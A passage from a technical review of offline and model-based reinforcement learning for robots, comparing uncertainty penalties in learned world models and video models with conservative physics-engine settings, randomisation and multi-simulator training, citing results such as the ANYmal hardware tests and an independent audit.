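*RECON*, from *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), both penalizes and rewards uncertainty. It learns to imitate an expert and can interact with the real environment during training. Its main policy loses reward when the models in the ensemble disagree. If that policy also collected all the data, it would keep returning to states the model already predicts well, and the model would stay inaccurate just outside them. A small disturbance could then push the robot into a state that the data don't cover.

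RECON therefore trains a second policy, the explorer, whose reward rises with disagreement. Many uncertain states are irrelevant to the task, so RECON multiplies the disagreement bonus by a *recoverability* score. To compute this score, it runs the main policy in the model from the last state of an imagined explorer rollout and checks whether the policy returns to behaviour like the expert's. In a real episode of 500 steps, the explorer controls 150, in short windows spread throughout. Only the main policy is used after training.

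On eight simulated walking, navigation and object-handling tasks, RECON imitated the expert better than earlier methods with the same amount of real interaction. But its recoverability score comes from the learned model, starting in states where that model is least reliable, so the explorer could enter a state that only looks recoverable. This wastes a few steps in simulation but could break a real robot.

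### Which data favour which approach?

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* sorts its 33 datasets by the quality of the recorded behaviour and by how much variety it contains. It then counts how often NEUBAY was the best method or statistically indistinguishable from it:

| Recorded behaviour | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
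| Medium quality, moderate variety | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, little variety | 15 | 3 |

The grouping is rough, counting even data that come partly from expert policies as medium quality, but the pattern fits the theory. Staying close to the data works well when they are narrow but show competent behaviour, and the models can learn little from them about anything else. When the recorded behaviour is poor, staying close to it guarantees a poor result. On Walker2d's random data, NEUBAY scored 34.1 without a penalty and 0.0 with a penalty weight of 5. But 34.1 is still only about a third of expert performance, so dropping the penalty doesn't make up for skills missing from the data.

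Whether pessimism helps depends as much on the harm a mistake can do as on the data. In the bandit, trying the second arm loses little reward because a bad pull does no lasting harm. Suppose instead that a single pull of the second arm ends the episode if that arm is the bad one. The policy that tries it would then earn almost nothing in the bad case and 90 in the good one, an average of about 45. Always picking the first arm earns 50, so even under the Bayesian objective, the best policy would avoid the second arm.

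## Does the method hold up on robots and in video world models?

Testing a bad policy on a benchmark like D4RL takes only computing time, but a fall can damage a real robot, and nobody can test hundreds of policies on one to find the best penalty weight. The main hardware evidence for an uncertainty penalty comes from the ANYmal robot. In an independent audit of that system, only the released model and close copies of it produced walking policies. Researchers now also train robot policies inside video-generating models, where they mostly rely on defences other than uncertainty penalties.

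### Walking on real hardware

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) report the hardware results in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, a revision of their earlier ANYmal paper that renames the model from RWM-O to RWM-U (uncertainty-aware Robotic World Model). They combine MOPO's penalty with PPO and call the result MOPO-PPO. The penalty is λ times the disagreement between the model's five prediction heads. Rollouts last 100 steps, far longer than MOPO's, so errors can build up over many more steps.

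They trained policies with several values of the penalty weight λ and ran each one outside the model. With λ at 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards in the model, but outside it the robot moved unsteadily, collided or failed to walk. With λ at 2 or more, it stood in place or made only small movements. With λ at 1, it walked. They describe the same pattern on the real ANYmal and on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 controlled joints, though they don't give scores for the hardware runs at each weight.

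Increasing the weight fourfold is therefore enough to take it from too small to too large, a much narrower range than in the earlier example with actions A and B. Someone who couldn't test policies outside the model would have little evidence for choosing a weight within that range.

In simulation, Li and colleagues compared MOPO-PPO with four other methods on three tasks: reaching with a robot arm, and following speed commands with ANYmal and with the G1. MOPO-PPO did best overall. MBPO, which has no uncertainty penalty, worked on the arm when the data covered the task well. On the walking robots, policies trained with MBPO, or with a version of it that used PPO, collided and fell.

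Ordinary MOPO, which uses soft actor-critic instead of PPO, was also much weaker at walking than at reaching, so the penalty was not enough without a suitable training algorithm. Li and colleagues say engineers have generally found PPO more reliable for legged robots, for reasons that are still unclear.

For the hardware test, they mixed simulated and real data in different proportions and scored the resulting policies on the real ANYmal:

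| Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Score on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 ± 0.04 |

The policy that collected the data scored 0.79. A policy trained in a carefully tuned physics simulator instead of a learned model scored 0.88. The best mixture beat the simulator-trained policy by 0.03, which is no more than the spread in the mixture's results, so the safest reading is that the two are about equally good.

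The hour of real walking described earlier corresponds to the 200,000 real transitions in the second row. It made up only a fifth of the best policy's data, and the rest came from a physics simulator. (The last two rows would need two to three times as much real data as the hour that Li and colleagues say they collected in total, and they don't explain the difference.)

Using more real data and less simulated data made the policy worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to the real data's lack of variety, since the robot walked carefully and its log contains no failures. The simulated data covered far more kinds of behaviour because it came from many stages of policy training under heavily randomised conditions. Real logs also lack contact labels, which record when a knee or foot touches something. Predicting rewards well requires these labels, and without them training wasn't fully stable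 even with the penalty.

Li and colleagues describe their result as the first successful deployment of offline model-based reinforcement learning on a physical robot. *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (2023) had already trained a world model on recorded data from a real robot, but then fine-tuned it on new data. The claim to be first therefore depends on excluding methods that collect new data.

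### The audit's policies

Singh also tested whether other models of ANYmal could produce a walking policy. Singh built the test environment, a MuJoCo model of the robot, by hand from the manufacturer's description and adjusted the motors and ground contact to match the released recording. The policy released by Li and colleagues fell in only 1 of 80 episodes, so walking was possible in this environment.

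Singh then trained new policies with the released code. A policy trained in the released model fell in 10% of test episodes. Singh also trained three simulators from scratch on the released recording, with the same network design but only one head. Policies trained in these simulators fell in every test episode, although their returns in imagination were 3.79, 3.95 and 5.13, compared with 2.07 in the released model.

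The rebuilt simulators had predicted held-out recordings accurately. But the recording contains 10,000 time steps of trotting and no falls, so they had no examples of falls to learn from. At most 0.2% of their imagined episodes ended in a fall. When Singh gave them the true history leading up to a real fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases.

The policies had also moved well outside the training data. Their imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from it than those of the policy released by Li and colleagues, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released model.

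These simulators had only one head, and so no disagreement to penalise, so they show what happens without a penalty. Singh therefore trained a five-headed version on the same recording and trained two policies in it with the penalty. One stood still, and the other fell in every test episode. Li and colleagues saw the first failure when the penalty weight was too large and the second when it was too small, but here both occurred at the same weight.

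### Ending the episode to escape the penalty

A lack of data was an obvious explanation, so Singh generated 6 million transitions in MuJoCo. Just over half came from the released policy, and the rest included data from worse policies, heavy noise, random movement and varied physics. When predicting eight steps ahead, a new five-headed simulator trained on this data had about a quarter of the error of a baseline that assumes nothing changes. But as a policy trained in this simulator, its imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1. The policy had learned to end each episode immediately because the penalty outweighed any reward it could get by walking.

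Some simple numbers show why this is the best strategy in such a model. Suppose each step of good walking gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.99:

| Penalty per step | Return from walking on | Return from ending after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | −50 | −0.5 |

Once the penalty exceeds the reward, the policy gains by ending the episode, as in the earlier race with a reward of −1 per step. In this model, a separate network predicts falls, so the policy can end the episode with any movement that this network classifies as a fall.

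The simulators that Singh trained from scratch on MuJoCo data used the same penalty weight as the released model. Their heads disagreed by 1.08 to 2.04, compared with an average of 0.46 in the released model while the released policy walked inside it. A weight that works for one model can therefore be far too high for another model of the same robot, even when both have the same network design.

A large enough negative reward for falling, like the one MOReL gives for its HALT state, would remove the incentive. But it would also teach the policy to avoid whatever the fall predictor flags, and that predictor can miss real falls and flag safe states. Singh didn't test this.

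Singh later found that the training had given too little weight to errors in body tilt and vertical speed, and had covered only about a tenth of the data. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 6 million transitions are too few for a walking policy.

### Better predictions, worse policies

Singh next fine-tuned the released model on data from the MuJoCo robot, producing 18 slightly different copies. All 18 predicted the test physics better than the original over one and eight steps, but 13 produced policies that failed. At the original learning rate, 20 fine-tuning steps were enough to cause such failures.

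The best way to predict success was to run the released policy inside each copy before training a new policy there. This test measured how well the released policy followed its commands and how much the heads disagreed, and each measurement had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well the newly trained policies walked. In most of the copies, the heads disagreed more than in the released model. With λ unchanged, this increases the penalty for walking, which may be why the policies failed, but Singh hasn't tested that explanation. Both measurements may also reflect only how much each copy differed from the original. The test requires a policy that already walks, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

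Like the calibration measurements, these tests cover only one robot trotting on flat ground, and the policies were tested only on the hand-built MuJoCo robot. Singh trained most policies for 500 updates on a laptop, while Li and colleagues used 2,500. Even policies from the released model were immature, falling in 37% of episodes in the main comparison.

These results therefore don't contradict the hardware scores, which came from policies trained for longer and on far more varied data. Both studies indicate that recordings of careful walking are a poor basis for a simulator, and both suggest that the penalty works only within a narrow range of weights. According to the audit, this range can also shift when the model changes.

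### Learning from camera images

A robot that handles objects usually has to work from camera images, which contain far more information than the 45 numbers in ANYmal's state. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations*, tested whether a penalty works in this setting. They started from DreamerV2, one of the Dreamer family of models described earlier, gave it seven prediction heads and subtracted the heads' disagreement from the reward:

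penalty = λ · Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²

Here μₖ is the prediction of head k and μ̄ is the average of all seven. The datasets followed D4RL's design but mostly held only 100,000 transitions. The table compares this method with simply imitating the recorded actions, on a scale where 100 is the highest possible return:

| Dataset | Walker, model with penalty | Walker, imitation | Cheetah, model with penalty | Cheetah, imitation |
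|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.7 | 2.0 | 31.7 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 56.5 | 16.5 | 61.6 | 25.0 |
| Medium | 34.1 | 40.9 | 17.2 | 51.6 |
| Medium-expert | 43.9 | 47.7 | 10.4 | 57.5 |
| Expert | 4.8 | 91.5 | 10.9 | 67.4 |

The method did well on varied data, even when the recorded behaviour was poor, but failed almost completely on expert data. Five times as much expert data raised the scores only to 7.1 and 11.3. On a third task, making a humanoid walk, the method scored near zero on every dataset.

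Lu and colleagues found that the penalty carried little information in models trained on expert data. They measured how much the heads within each of several Walker models disagreed on states from the random dataset, which an expert almost never visits. Average disagreement was 0.262 for the model trained on expert data and 0.341 for the one trained on medium data, even though the expert-data model should have been the most uncertain there. With so little variety in its training data, its heads had apparently learned to agree nearly everywhere.

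DreamerV2 normally imagines rollouts of 15 steps, but 5 steps worked better here, and going back to 15 lowered the scores by 15.8% on average. Lu and colleagues think this is because the policy exploited the model more in longer rollouts, despite the penalty. They also had to lower the penalty's weight from its default of 10 to 3 for some datasets.

### Training robot policies in generated video

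Much recent work uses models that generate video. The policy is usually a *vision-language-action* model, or VLA, which receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers first train it to imitate human demonstrations. They then train it further in the video model, which generates the next few frames from each batch of actions. A separate network classifies whether the task succeeded in the resulting video, and its output determines the reward. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that the videos generated during this training depend on the current policy, so errors build up along the path the policy takes.

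In this field, a *hallucination* is generated video that doesn't match what the actions would really have done. *ProWorld* (2026) gives a typical example, in which the gripper misses an object but the video shows the object being lifted. If the policy is rewarded for that apparent lift, it learns to repeat the actions that missed the object.

*DreamTrue* (2026) measured how often such errors make a policy look better than it is. It took 240 sequences of actions from four VLA policies on three two-armed tasks, generated a video for each, and had people judge whether the video showed a success. It then compared these judgements with the outcomes in a physics simulator. For an existing video model, the relation was roughly

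apparent success rate = 0.919 × true success rate + 0.087

A policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, and one that really succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed about 91%. The error is largest for bad policies, as *GroundedDream* also found. After extra training to make the video follow the actions, the average error in the success rate fell from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points, and almost all of the overall bias disappeared.

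These policies weren't trained in the video model being tested, so the figures measure how much error a policy could exploit, but not how much it would. *GroundedDream* comes closer to measuring exploitation. It trained a policy in a video model for 50 rounds, recorded its actions there, and replayed them in a physics simulator from the same starting position. It then compared the reward in the video model with the outcome in the simulator. Agreement between the two, measured by a score that averages accuracy on successes and failures (macro-F1), was 80.3% for an ordinary video model and 86.2% for one trained to follow physical dynamics more closely.

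Most of the rewards were therefore still correct after 50 rounds, and there was no collapse like the one in the Doom game. But this check covered only one task and one training run. Across three tasks, training in the improved model and updating the policy's own video predictions together raised the real success rate in the simulator from 53.3% to 90.0%.

### Failures, fresh data and shorter rollouts

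Most defences in this field try to correct the video model rather than estimate its uncertainty. One approach is to add failures to its training data, which usually consist of successful demonstrations. *ProWorld* added failed attempts generated in a physics simulator, which made the predicted success rates less inflated. Across three policies and four tasks, these rates had a correlation of 0.95 with those on real robots. *PlayWorld* (2026) instead let a robot play with objects on its own, which produces many kinds of contact and many failures, and reached a correlation of 0.88.

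Another approach is to collect new data as the policy changes, which offline learning does not do. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) alternates between training the policy in the video model and retraining the video model on the new policy's real attempts. After two rounds, success on two real tasks rose by 36.7% and 26.6%.

*VLAW* (2026) also fine-tunes its video model on real attempts, including failures, and adds a form of pessimism to the reward. A vision-language model judges whether each attempt succeeded, and the policy gets a reward only if that model's confidence passes an adjustable threshold. A higher threshold rejects more false successes but also some real ones. It doesn't help when the video model generates a convincing success that wouldn't have happened in reality.

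*World-Gymnast* (2026) uses GPT-4o as the judge and tells it in the prompt that the video is generated and may contain artefacts. This could stop the judge from failing a good attempt because of a blurry frame, but it might also make the judge more likely to overlook an object that jumps into the gripper.

*WoVR* (2026) names hallucination as a central obstacle to training policies in video models and combines several defences against it. It makes the video model follow actions more closely, starts rollouts from selected key frames so that each needs fewer generated steps, and updates the model as the policy changes. Starting from key frames resembles MBPO's short rollouts from recorded states. *WoVR+* (2026) extends the approach to longer tasks and several cameras.

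Stopping a rollout early can also prevent a policy from collecting false rewards. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), the policy gets a reward of 1 at each step that a classifier labels as task completion. The rollout ends once the classifier is more than 90% confident, so the policy can't keep collecting this reward indefinitely. The ANYmal policies had the opposite incentive, since they gained by ending an episode that should have continued. *Dream to Remember* judged a second world model's predictions too inaccurate to train a policy on and used that model only to rehearse old skills, without any reward.

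### A penalty for doubtful video

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, use a defence much closer to MOPO's. They train a separate network to estimate how badly the video model hallucinates. To get training examples, they generate video from recorded actions and compare it with the real recording in four ways: visual similarity, depth, motion and image quality. The result is a score H between 0 and 1. During policy training, the network estimates H for each short stretch of generated video, and the reward R becomes

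R̂ = (1 − α · H) · R

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Because this multiplies the reward instead of subtracting from it, the result can't fall below zero as long as R isn't negative and α is at most 1. A policy therefore can't gain by ending an episode early to avoid the penalty, as it did in the ANYmal simulator.

The training algorithm then compares several rollouts of the same task and favours those with above-average rewards. Suppose two of four rollouts appear to succeed, with a reward of 1 each, and the other two fail. One of the successes has an H of 0.2 and the other 0.8. The table shows how strongly training encourages or discourages each rollout:

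| α | Success with H = 0.2 | Success with H = 0.8 | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| 0.3 | 1.04 | 0.68 | −0.86 |
| 1 | 1.45 | −0.13 | −0.66 |

With α at 1, training slightly discourages the doubtful success. But if both successes had an H of 0.8, the results would be the same as with no penalty, because the algorithm uses only differences within the group. M2AC's ranking has the same weakness.

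Unlike ensemble disagreement, H comes from examples of the model's real mistakes, so it could in principle detect errors that all members of an ensemble share. But those examples all come from recorded actions, and the policy may take different ones. Chen and colleagues also note that the score is only a proxy for physical accuracy. A sharp, smooth video of an object the gripper never touched could still get a low H.

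They tested the method on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The average success rate was 63.7%, compared with 48.7% before reinforcement learning and 60.9% for their own version of WoVR, which left out the updates to the video model. The best α was 0.3 on two groups of tasks and 1 on the third. As with MOPO, they had to test policies outside the model to find it. An α of 0.1 gave the slowest improvement on all three groups, which suggests that the penalty helps. However, the success rate reported for the third group is inconsistent, at 66.2% in the analysis of α and 61.6% in the main results. The lower figure is below WoVR's 64.0%.

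On a real G1 robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts at two tasks, putting a tissue in a box and placing headphones on a stand. The original policy succeeded in 27 and WoVR in 29. With so few attempts, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

### How much of the gain reaches the robot?

*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) compared seven video models as training environments, on two simulated tasks and with three ways of calculating the reward. Every combination improved on the policy that had only imitated demonstrations, but training in the physics simulator worked better. On a real robot that had to lift a bottle, policies trained in the two best video models completed 25% and 30% of the task's stages, compared with 10% for the imitation policy.

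*WorldArena 2.0* reports the best score reached at any point in training, so these simulator results show how good a policy can get in each video model, but not whether it would have stayed that good. In Kieto's battle game, where real wins repeatedly rose and then collapsed, the best score would have recorded only the peak. Someone training a policy without access to the real environment wouldn't know when to stop.

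## How does this compare with setting a physics engine conservatively by hand?

Legged robots usually learn to walk in a physics engine rather than a learned model. Engines make errors too, mainly because they advance time in small steps and simplify contact between bodies. The definition of exploitability in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares any two sets of dynamics, so it also applies to engines. Engineers have long tried to prevent exploitation by hand, with conservative engine settings, limits on the robot and extra reward terms.

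### Exploits of hand-written physics

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs and robot designs by repeatedly keeping and varying the best-scoring candidates. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. Some of the swimmers reached impossible speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. Sims's simulator used Euler's method, which treats velocity and force as constant during each time step. The resulting errors added energy to fast motion.

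A block on a spring shows why a policy gains from twitching. If the time step is h and the block oscillates at ω radians per second, each step of Euler's method multiplies its energy by 1 + h²ω². With steps of 0.01 seconds, the energy of a block that oscillates once a second grows by 48% each second. If the block oscillates five times a second, its energy grows about 12,000-fold each second.

The jumpers exploited a different error, a bug in the collision code that threw them into the air when they knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together. After Sims fixed these errors, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

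A search can exploit small modelling errors as well as outright bugs. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, evolved walks for a small four-legged robot whose controller has only two adjustable numbers. Over ten runs, the best walks averaged 1,294 mm in ten seconds in the simulator, but only 411 mm on the real robot. The researchers then tested 5,500 settings in the simulator and 5,500 on the robot. The simulator had four separate regions of good settings, while the robot seemed to have only one that mattered. The simulator modelled slipping feet poorly, and unstable walks magnified its small errors. Many settings worked well in both, but the score didn't steer the search towards them.

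### What engineers change

The most direct defence is to change how the engine handles contact. When two bodies overlap, the engine has to push them apart. PhysX, the engine behind Isaac Lab, does this within a single time step unless an engineer limits the separation speed. Removing a 21.5-millimetre overlap in a 4-millisecond step requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second. With a limit of 1 metre per second, the separation takes about 22 milliseconds. NVIDIA recommends such a limit in its PhysX documentation for bodies that start out overlapping. MuJoCo spreads the push over several steps, at a rate set by a time constant.

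Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, tested these settings on a benchmark task in which a robot puts a can in a basket. PhysX sometimes reported that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall when the two weren't touching, and then threw the can out. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket in 300 poses, with no robot present. They counted it as thrown if it reached 1 metre per second and travelled at least 4 cm:

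| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, benchmark settings | 91% | 8.77 |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 |
| PhysX, separation speed at most 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 |
| PhysX, separation speed at most 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 |

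A stricter setting isn't always safer. Adding solver iterations, which should make the contact forces more accurate, nearly doubled the can's speed here because the engine was solving more precisely for a contact that didn't exist.

A setting that removes the error can also make a policy fail more often at its task. Zhou and colleagues kept the 1 metre per second limit on while LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts video along with its actions, attempted five tasks with containers. Its overall success rate rose from 81.8% to 87.1%, but on one task, placing an object in a basket, it fell from 90% to 50%. For a second policy, HyVLA, the overall rate fell from 90.7% to 78.4%.

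Correcting the cause of the error worked better. PhysX's collision detection used a fixed threshold that was too large for the small pieces of a thin wall. With a smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts instead of 89, and the engine threw no objects. LingBot-VA's results on 39 other tasks barely changed. These policies hadn't learned to exploit the error, and it mostly made them fail. The experiments therefore show which settings remove the error, but not how much each would reduce exploitation during training.

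Engineers can also set a physics engine's parameters to cautious values. If a floor's measured friction coefficient is between 0.6 and 0.9, setting it to 0.5 keeps a walking policy from relying on grip that may not be there. But the cautious direction depends on the task, and low friction is the optimistic assumption for a robot that has to slide a box across the same floor. Engineers face similar choices for motor strength, control delay and sensor noise.

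The third kind of defence is in the reward. Li and colleagues kept several hand-set reward terms alongside their uncertainty penalty for ANYmal. At each step, they subtracted 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ times the sum of the squared joint torques, which comes to 0.12 when twelve joints each apply 20 newton metres and 0.48 when they each apply 40. They also subtracted 0.01 times the squared change in the action, and 1 for each knee that touched something.

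The two kinds of penalty serve different purposes. A violent movement may be common in the data, so that the model predicts it well, and still be bad for the motors. Model errors can affect the torque term, because the learned model predicts the torques, but they can't affect the action term, which depends only on the policy's outputs.

Making the engine more realistic or more cautious can also make learning harder. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty et al., 2026) describes this problem for large humanoids. If a robot becomes c times larger in every dimension, the stiffness its joint controllers need grows as c⁴, but its motors' torque grows only as c³. A robot twice the size needs 16 times the stiffness but has only 8 times the torque. A policy's random movements early in training then quickly hit the torque limits, and the policy learns little from them.

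Morgenstein and colleagues trained the Apollo humanoid in two stages to get around this. A first policy learned to walk in an idealised version of Isaac Lab, with no joint friction, control delay or torque limits. A second policy learned to imitate those movements in a MuJoCo model that engineers had carefully tuned and checked against the robot, and it ran on the robot without further training. The first policy could exploit the missing limits, but the second had to reproduce its movements in the tuned model. They don't report how well a policy trained in the MuJoCo model alone would have done.

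### One exploit under both defences

In another case from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator used larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, whose lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed these cells back out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

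The extra energy appears because the engine registers contact late. Suppose a 1 kg foot moves down at 1 metre per second, and the engine treats the ground as a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre. With a time step of 20 milliseconds, the foot can be 20 mm deep before the engine registers any contact. The spring then holds ½ × 10,000 × 0.02² = 2 joules, although the foot did no work to compress it. Even if the engine computes the rest of the bounce perfectly, the foot leaves the ground at about 2.2 metres per second. With a time step of 1 millisecond, it leaves at 1.005 metres per second.

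Once the researchers understood the cause, they increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a minimum size for the robots and changed how the simulator chose its time step. A limit on the separation speed would also have weakened the push. A reward term on torque might not have helped much, because the extra energy came from the ground and not from the robot's own effort. All these remedies depended on someone watching the robots and working out what was wrong.

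Suppose the policy learns in an ensemble of dynamics models with an uncertainty penalty. ANYmal's state doesn't include its height, so the model can't represent a sunken foot directly. The equivalent exploit would be a movement after which the model overestimates the body's speed.

Training data from a real robot contain no examples of a foot gaining energy by sinking into the floor. A policy may still find an unusual step that the model wrongly predicts will launch the body forwards. But the networks have no data on that step, so they are likely to predict different speeds. When they do, the penalty lowers the reward, even if nobody knew about the exploit in advance.

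If the data come from the faulty engine, this protection disappears. Suppose the log contains many sinking feet, and three networks predict that such a foot leaves the ground at 2.19, 2.20 and 2.21 metres per second. The predictions agree because all three networks have correctly learned what the engine does. More data from the engine would bring the predictions closer together, and testing on held-out engine data would reveal no problem. Disagreement between the networks can only show that the data leave a prediction open, so it can't detect errors in the data themselves.

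This matters for the ANYmal work because, as Singh found, the released recording must come from a simulator. At ten points every joint speed and command is exactly zero, which wouldn't happen on hardware. Disagreement among the five heads of a model fitted to this recording can indicate uncertainty about what the simulator would do, but not where the simulator differs from the robot. The policy that scored best on the real ANYmal had also learned from a model fitted mostly to simulated transitions.

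Adding real data helps only where it overlaps with the engine's data. If real and simulated feet land in the same way but leave the ground at different speeds, the networks will tend to predict a speed in between, with a large variance. MOPO's penalty uses that variance, so the penalty would rise. The ANYmal penalty uses only disagreement between the networks, which could stay low. If a movement occurs only in the engine's data, there is no real data to check it against.

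### Point by point

| | Uncertainty penalty | Conservative engine settings |
|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge about errors | Disagreement or predicted noise in models fitted to data | Engineers' measurements and experience |
| Where caution applies | Varies with the state and action | Mostly the same everywhere |
| Errors nobody foresaw | Lower reward, if the estimate is high there | Remain until someone notices them |
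| What needs tuning | Penalty weight, often also rollout length | Many settings, for each robot and engine |
| Typical failures | Misses errors that all networks share; too high a weight stops the robot moving | Misses unknown exploits; too much caution spoils tasks or slows learning |

A physics engine's main advantage is that it applies the same laws of mechanics in states that nobody has recorded. The simulators that Singh trained on a recording without falls missed nearly all the falls they were tested on. An engine can compute a fall without examples, although it may get the details of the impact wrong. Some hand-set limits, such as a cap on motor torque, also hold however wrong the model is, so no exploit can exceed them.

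The penalty's main advantage is that it can respond to an error nobody has thought of, while a patch usually removes only the exploit that prompted it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes physicists who used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, which their energy model allowed. They changed the model to rule this out, but the next search found a solution that broke a different law of physics, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

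Both approaches need retuning when the model changes. The right penalty weight can differ between two learned models of the same robot. Morgenstein and colleagues report that engine settings which match a robot in one simulator may not match it in another. Teams therefore tend to stay with one simulator even when another would suit their research better.

Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches in a controlled test. The closest evidence is the ANYmal hardware experiment, where they did about equally well. But the learned model was trained on so much simulated data that the experiment isn't a clean comparison.

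### Noise where the simulator is weak

Several methods fall between these two approaches. Nick Jakobi proposed the earliest in the 1990s, which was to hide the badly modelled parts of a simulator in an "envelope of noise". For the sinking foot, this could mean varying the upward push at random so that no policy could rely on it. Ha and Schmidhuber later added noise to every prediction of their Doom model, whereas Jakobi aimed the noise at the parts the simulator modelled badly.

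An engineer still has to know where those points are. According to Mouret and colleagues, Jakobi gave no general method for choosing what to make noisy or how. They say that finding a good choice often takes many experiments and is particularly hard for legged robots.

Their own method, the *transferability approach*, uses a few real tests to learn where the simulator is misleading. It describes each simulated walk by the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading. They run a few of these walks on the robot and measure how far the real path differs from the simulated one. The method then estimates this difference for other walks by averaging the measured differences, with more weight on similar walks. A robot that bounces unrealistically high in the simulator would stand out by its average height.

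The search looks for walks that cover a long distance in the simulator and have a high estimated transferability. Every 20 generations, the researchers run the most unusual candidate on the robot and update the estimate, for a total of about ten real tests over 200 generations. At the end, they choose the longest walk whose transferability is above a threshold they set.

The chosen walks covered similar distances in the simulator and in reality. On the real robot, they went further than walks found by any of the alternatives, including a direct search on the robot with 20 tests. They weren't the best possible walks in either setting, because more efficient walks often depend on finely tuned contact that the simulator models inaccurately.

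Like an uncertainty penalty, this method learns where to be cautious. But it measures the simulator's error against reality, so it can detect a mistake that several models share. However, it needs tests on a robot during training, which offline learning rules out. It also judges a whole walk at once, so it can't identify which step the policy should avoid. Ten tests helped a lot when the controller had only two settings to adjust, but a neural network policy can vary in far more ways.

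### Many versions of one engine

*Domain randomisation* trains a policy across many versions of a simulator, with different masses, friction, delays and so on. A policy that exploits one particular value then does badly in other versions. It can still overfit to the versions it has seen, as Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) show in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. They define the *simulation optimisation bias* as

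average over samples of (best score on n sampled simulators) − best average score over all simulators

This bias is never negative, for the same reason that the best of 1,000 noisy estimates is too high. In their example, a person in a catapult on either Mars or Venus wants to set the spring to fly as low as possible on average. The setting chosen using 30 samples of the two planets looked 0.91 metres better than the best any setting can really achieve. The bias shrinks as the number of sampled simulators grows.

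Their algorithm, SPOTA, uses this idea to decide when to stop training. It trains a candidate policy on one set of simulators. It then draws new sets and trains a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate. If the references do much better than the candidate on their own simulators, the candidate has probably overfitted, and the algorithm starts again with more simulators. It stops when a cautious estimate of the gap falls below a chosen threshold. The check takes a lot of simulation, so only a small part of the simulated data is used to train the policy that the robot will use.

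Muratore and colleagues tested the policies on two real machines, a tilting plate that must keep a ball at its centre and a cart that must balance a pole. Policies trained in a single simulator failed in all but two trials on the plate and in every trial on the cart, although they had solved both tasks in simulation. Policies trained with randomisation usually worked on the real machines.

EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives hard cases more weight. It runs the policy in many sampled simulators and trains only on the lowest-scoring attempts, such as the bottom 10%. This is a softer version of the max-min rule, which uses only the worst model. In the comparison by Muratore and colleagues, EPOpt did better in difficult simulators, such as those with low friction, and worse in the normal one.

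Morgenstein and colleagues write that too much randomisation makes policies overly cautious, and that developers now rely more on measuring the robot accurately. Randomisation also doesn't remove errors that every version of the simulator shares. If they all use the same time step and contact method, a foot can gain energy by sinking into the ground in all of them. The estimate in SPOTA wouldn't reveal this, because it compares the candidate policy only with policies from other versions of the same simulator.

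### Several engines at once

One way round this limit is to train in engines that handle contact differently. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, trained a simulated G1 humanoid to copy 14 human motions, with some copies of the robot in each of three simulators. They then tested the policies in MuJoCo, which they hadn't used for training. An attempt failed if the robot's body was ever more than half a metre out of position on average. The table gives some of the success rates:

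| Training simulators | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32.1% | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 12.1% |
| All three | 92.9% | 100% | 56.4% |

The first three rows show how closely a policy can depend on the simulator it learned in. IsaacGym and IsaacSim both use PhysX, but policies rarely transferred between them, so some of the difference must come from how each simulator sets up the robot and the engine. These policies learned without randomised physical values, which makes them depend on their simulator more than they would in normal practice.

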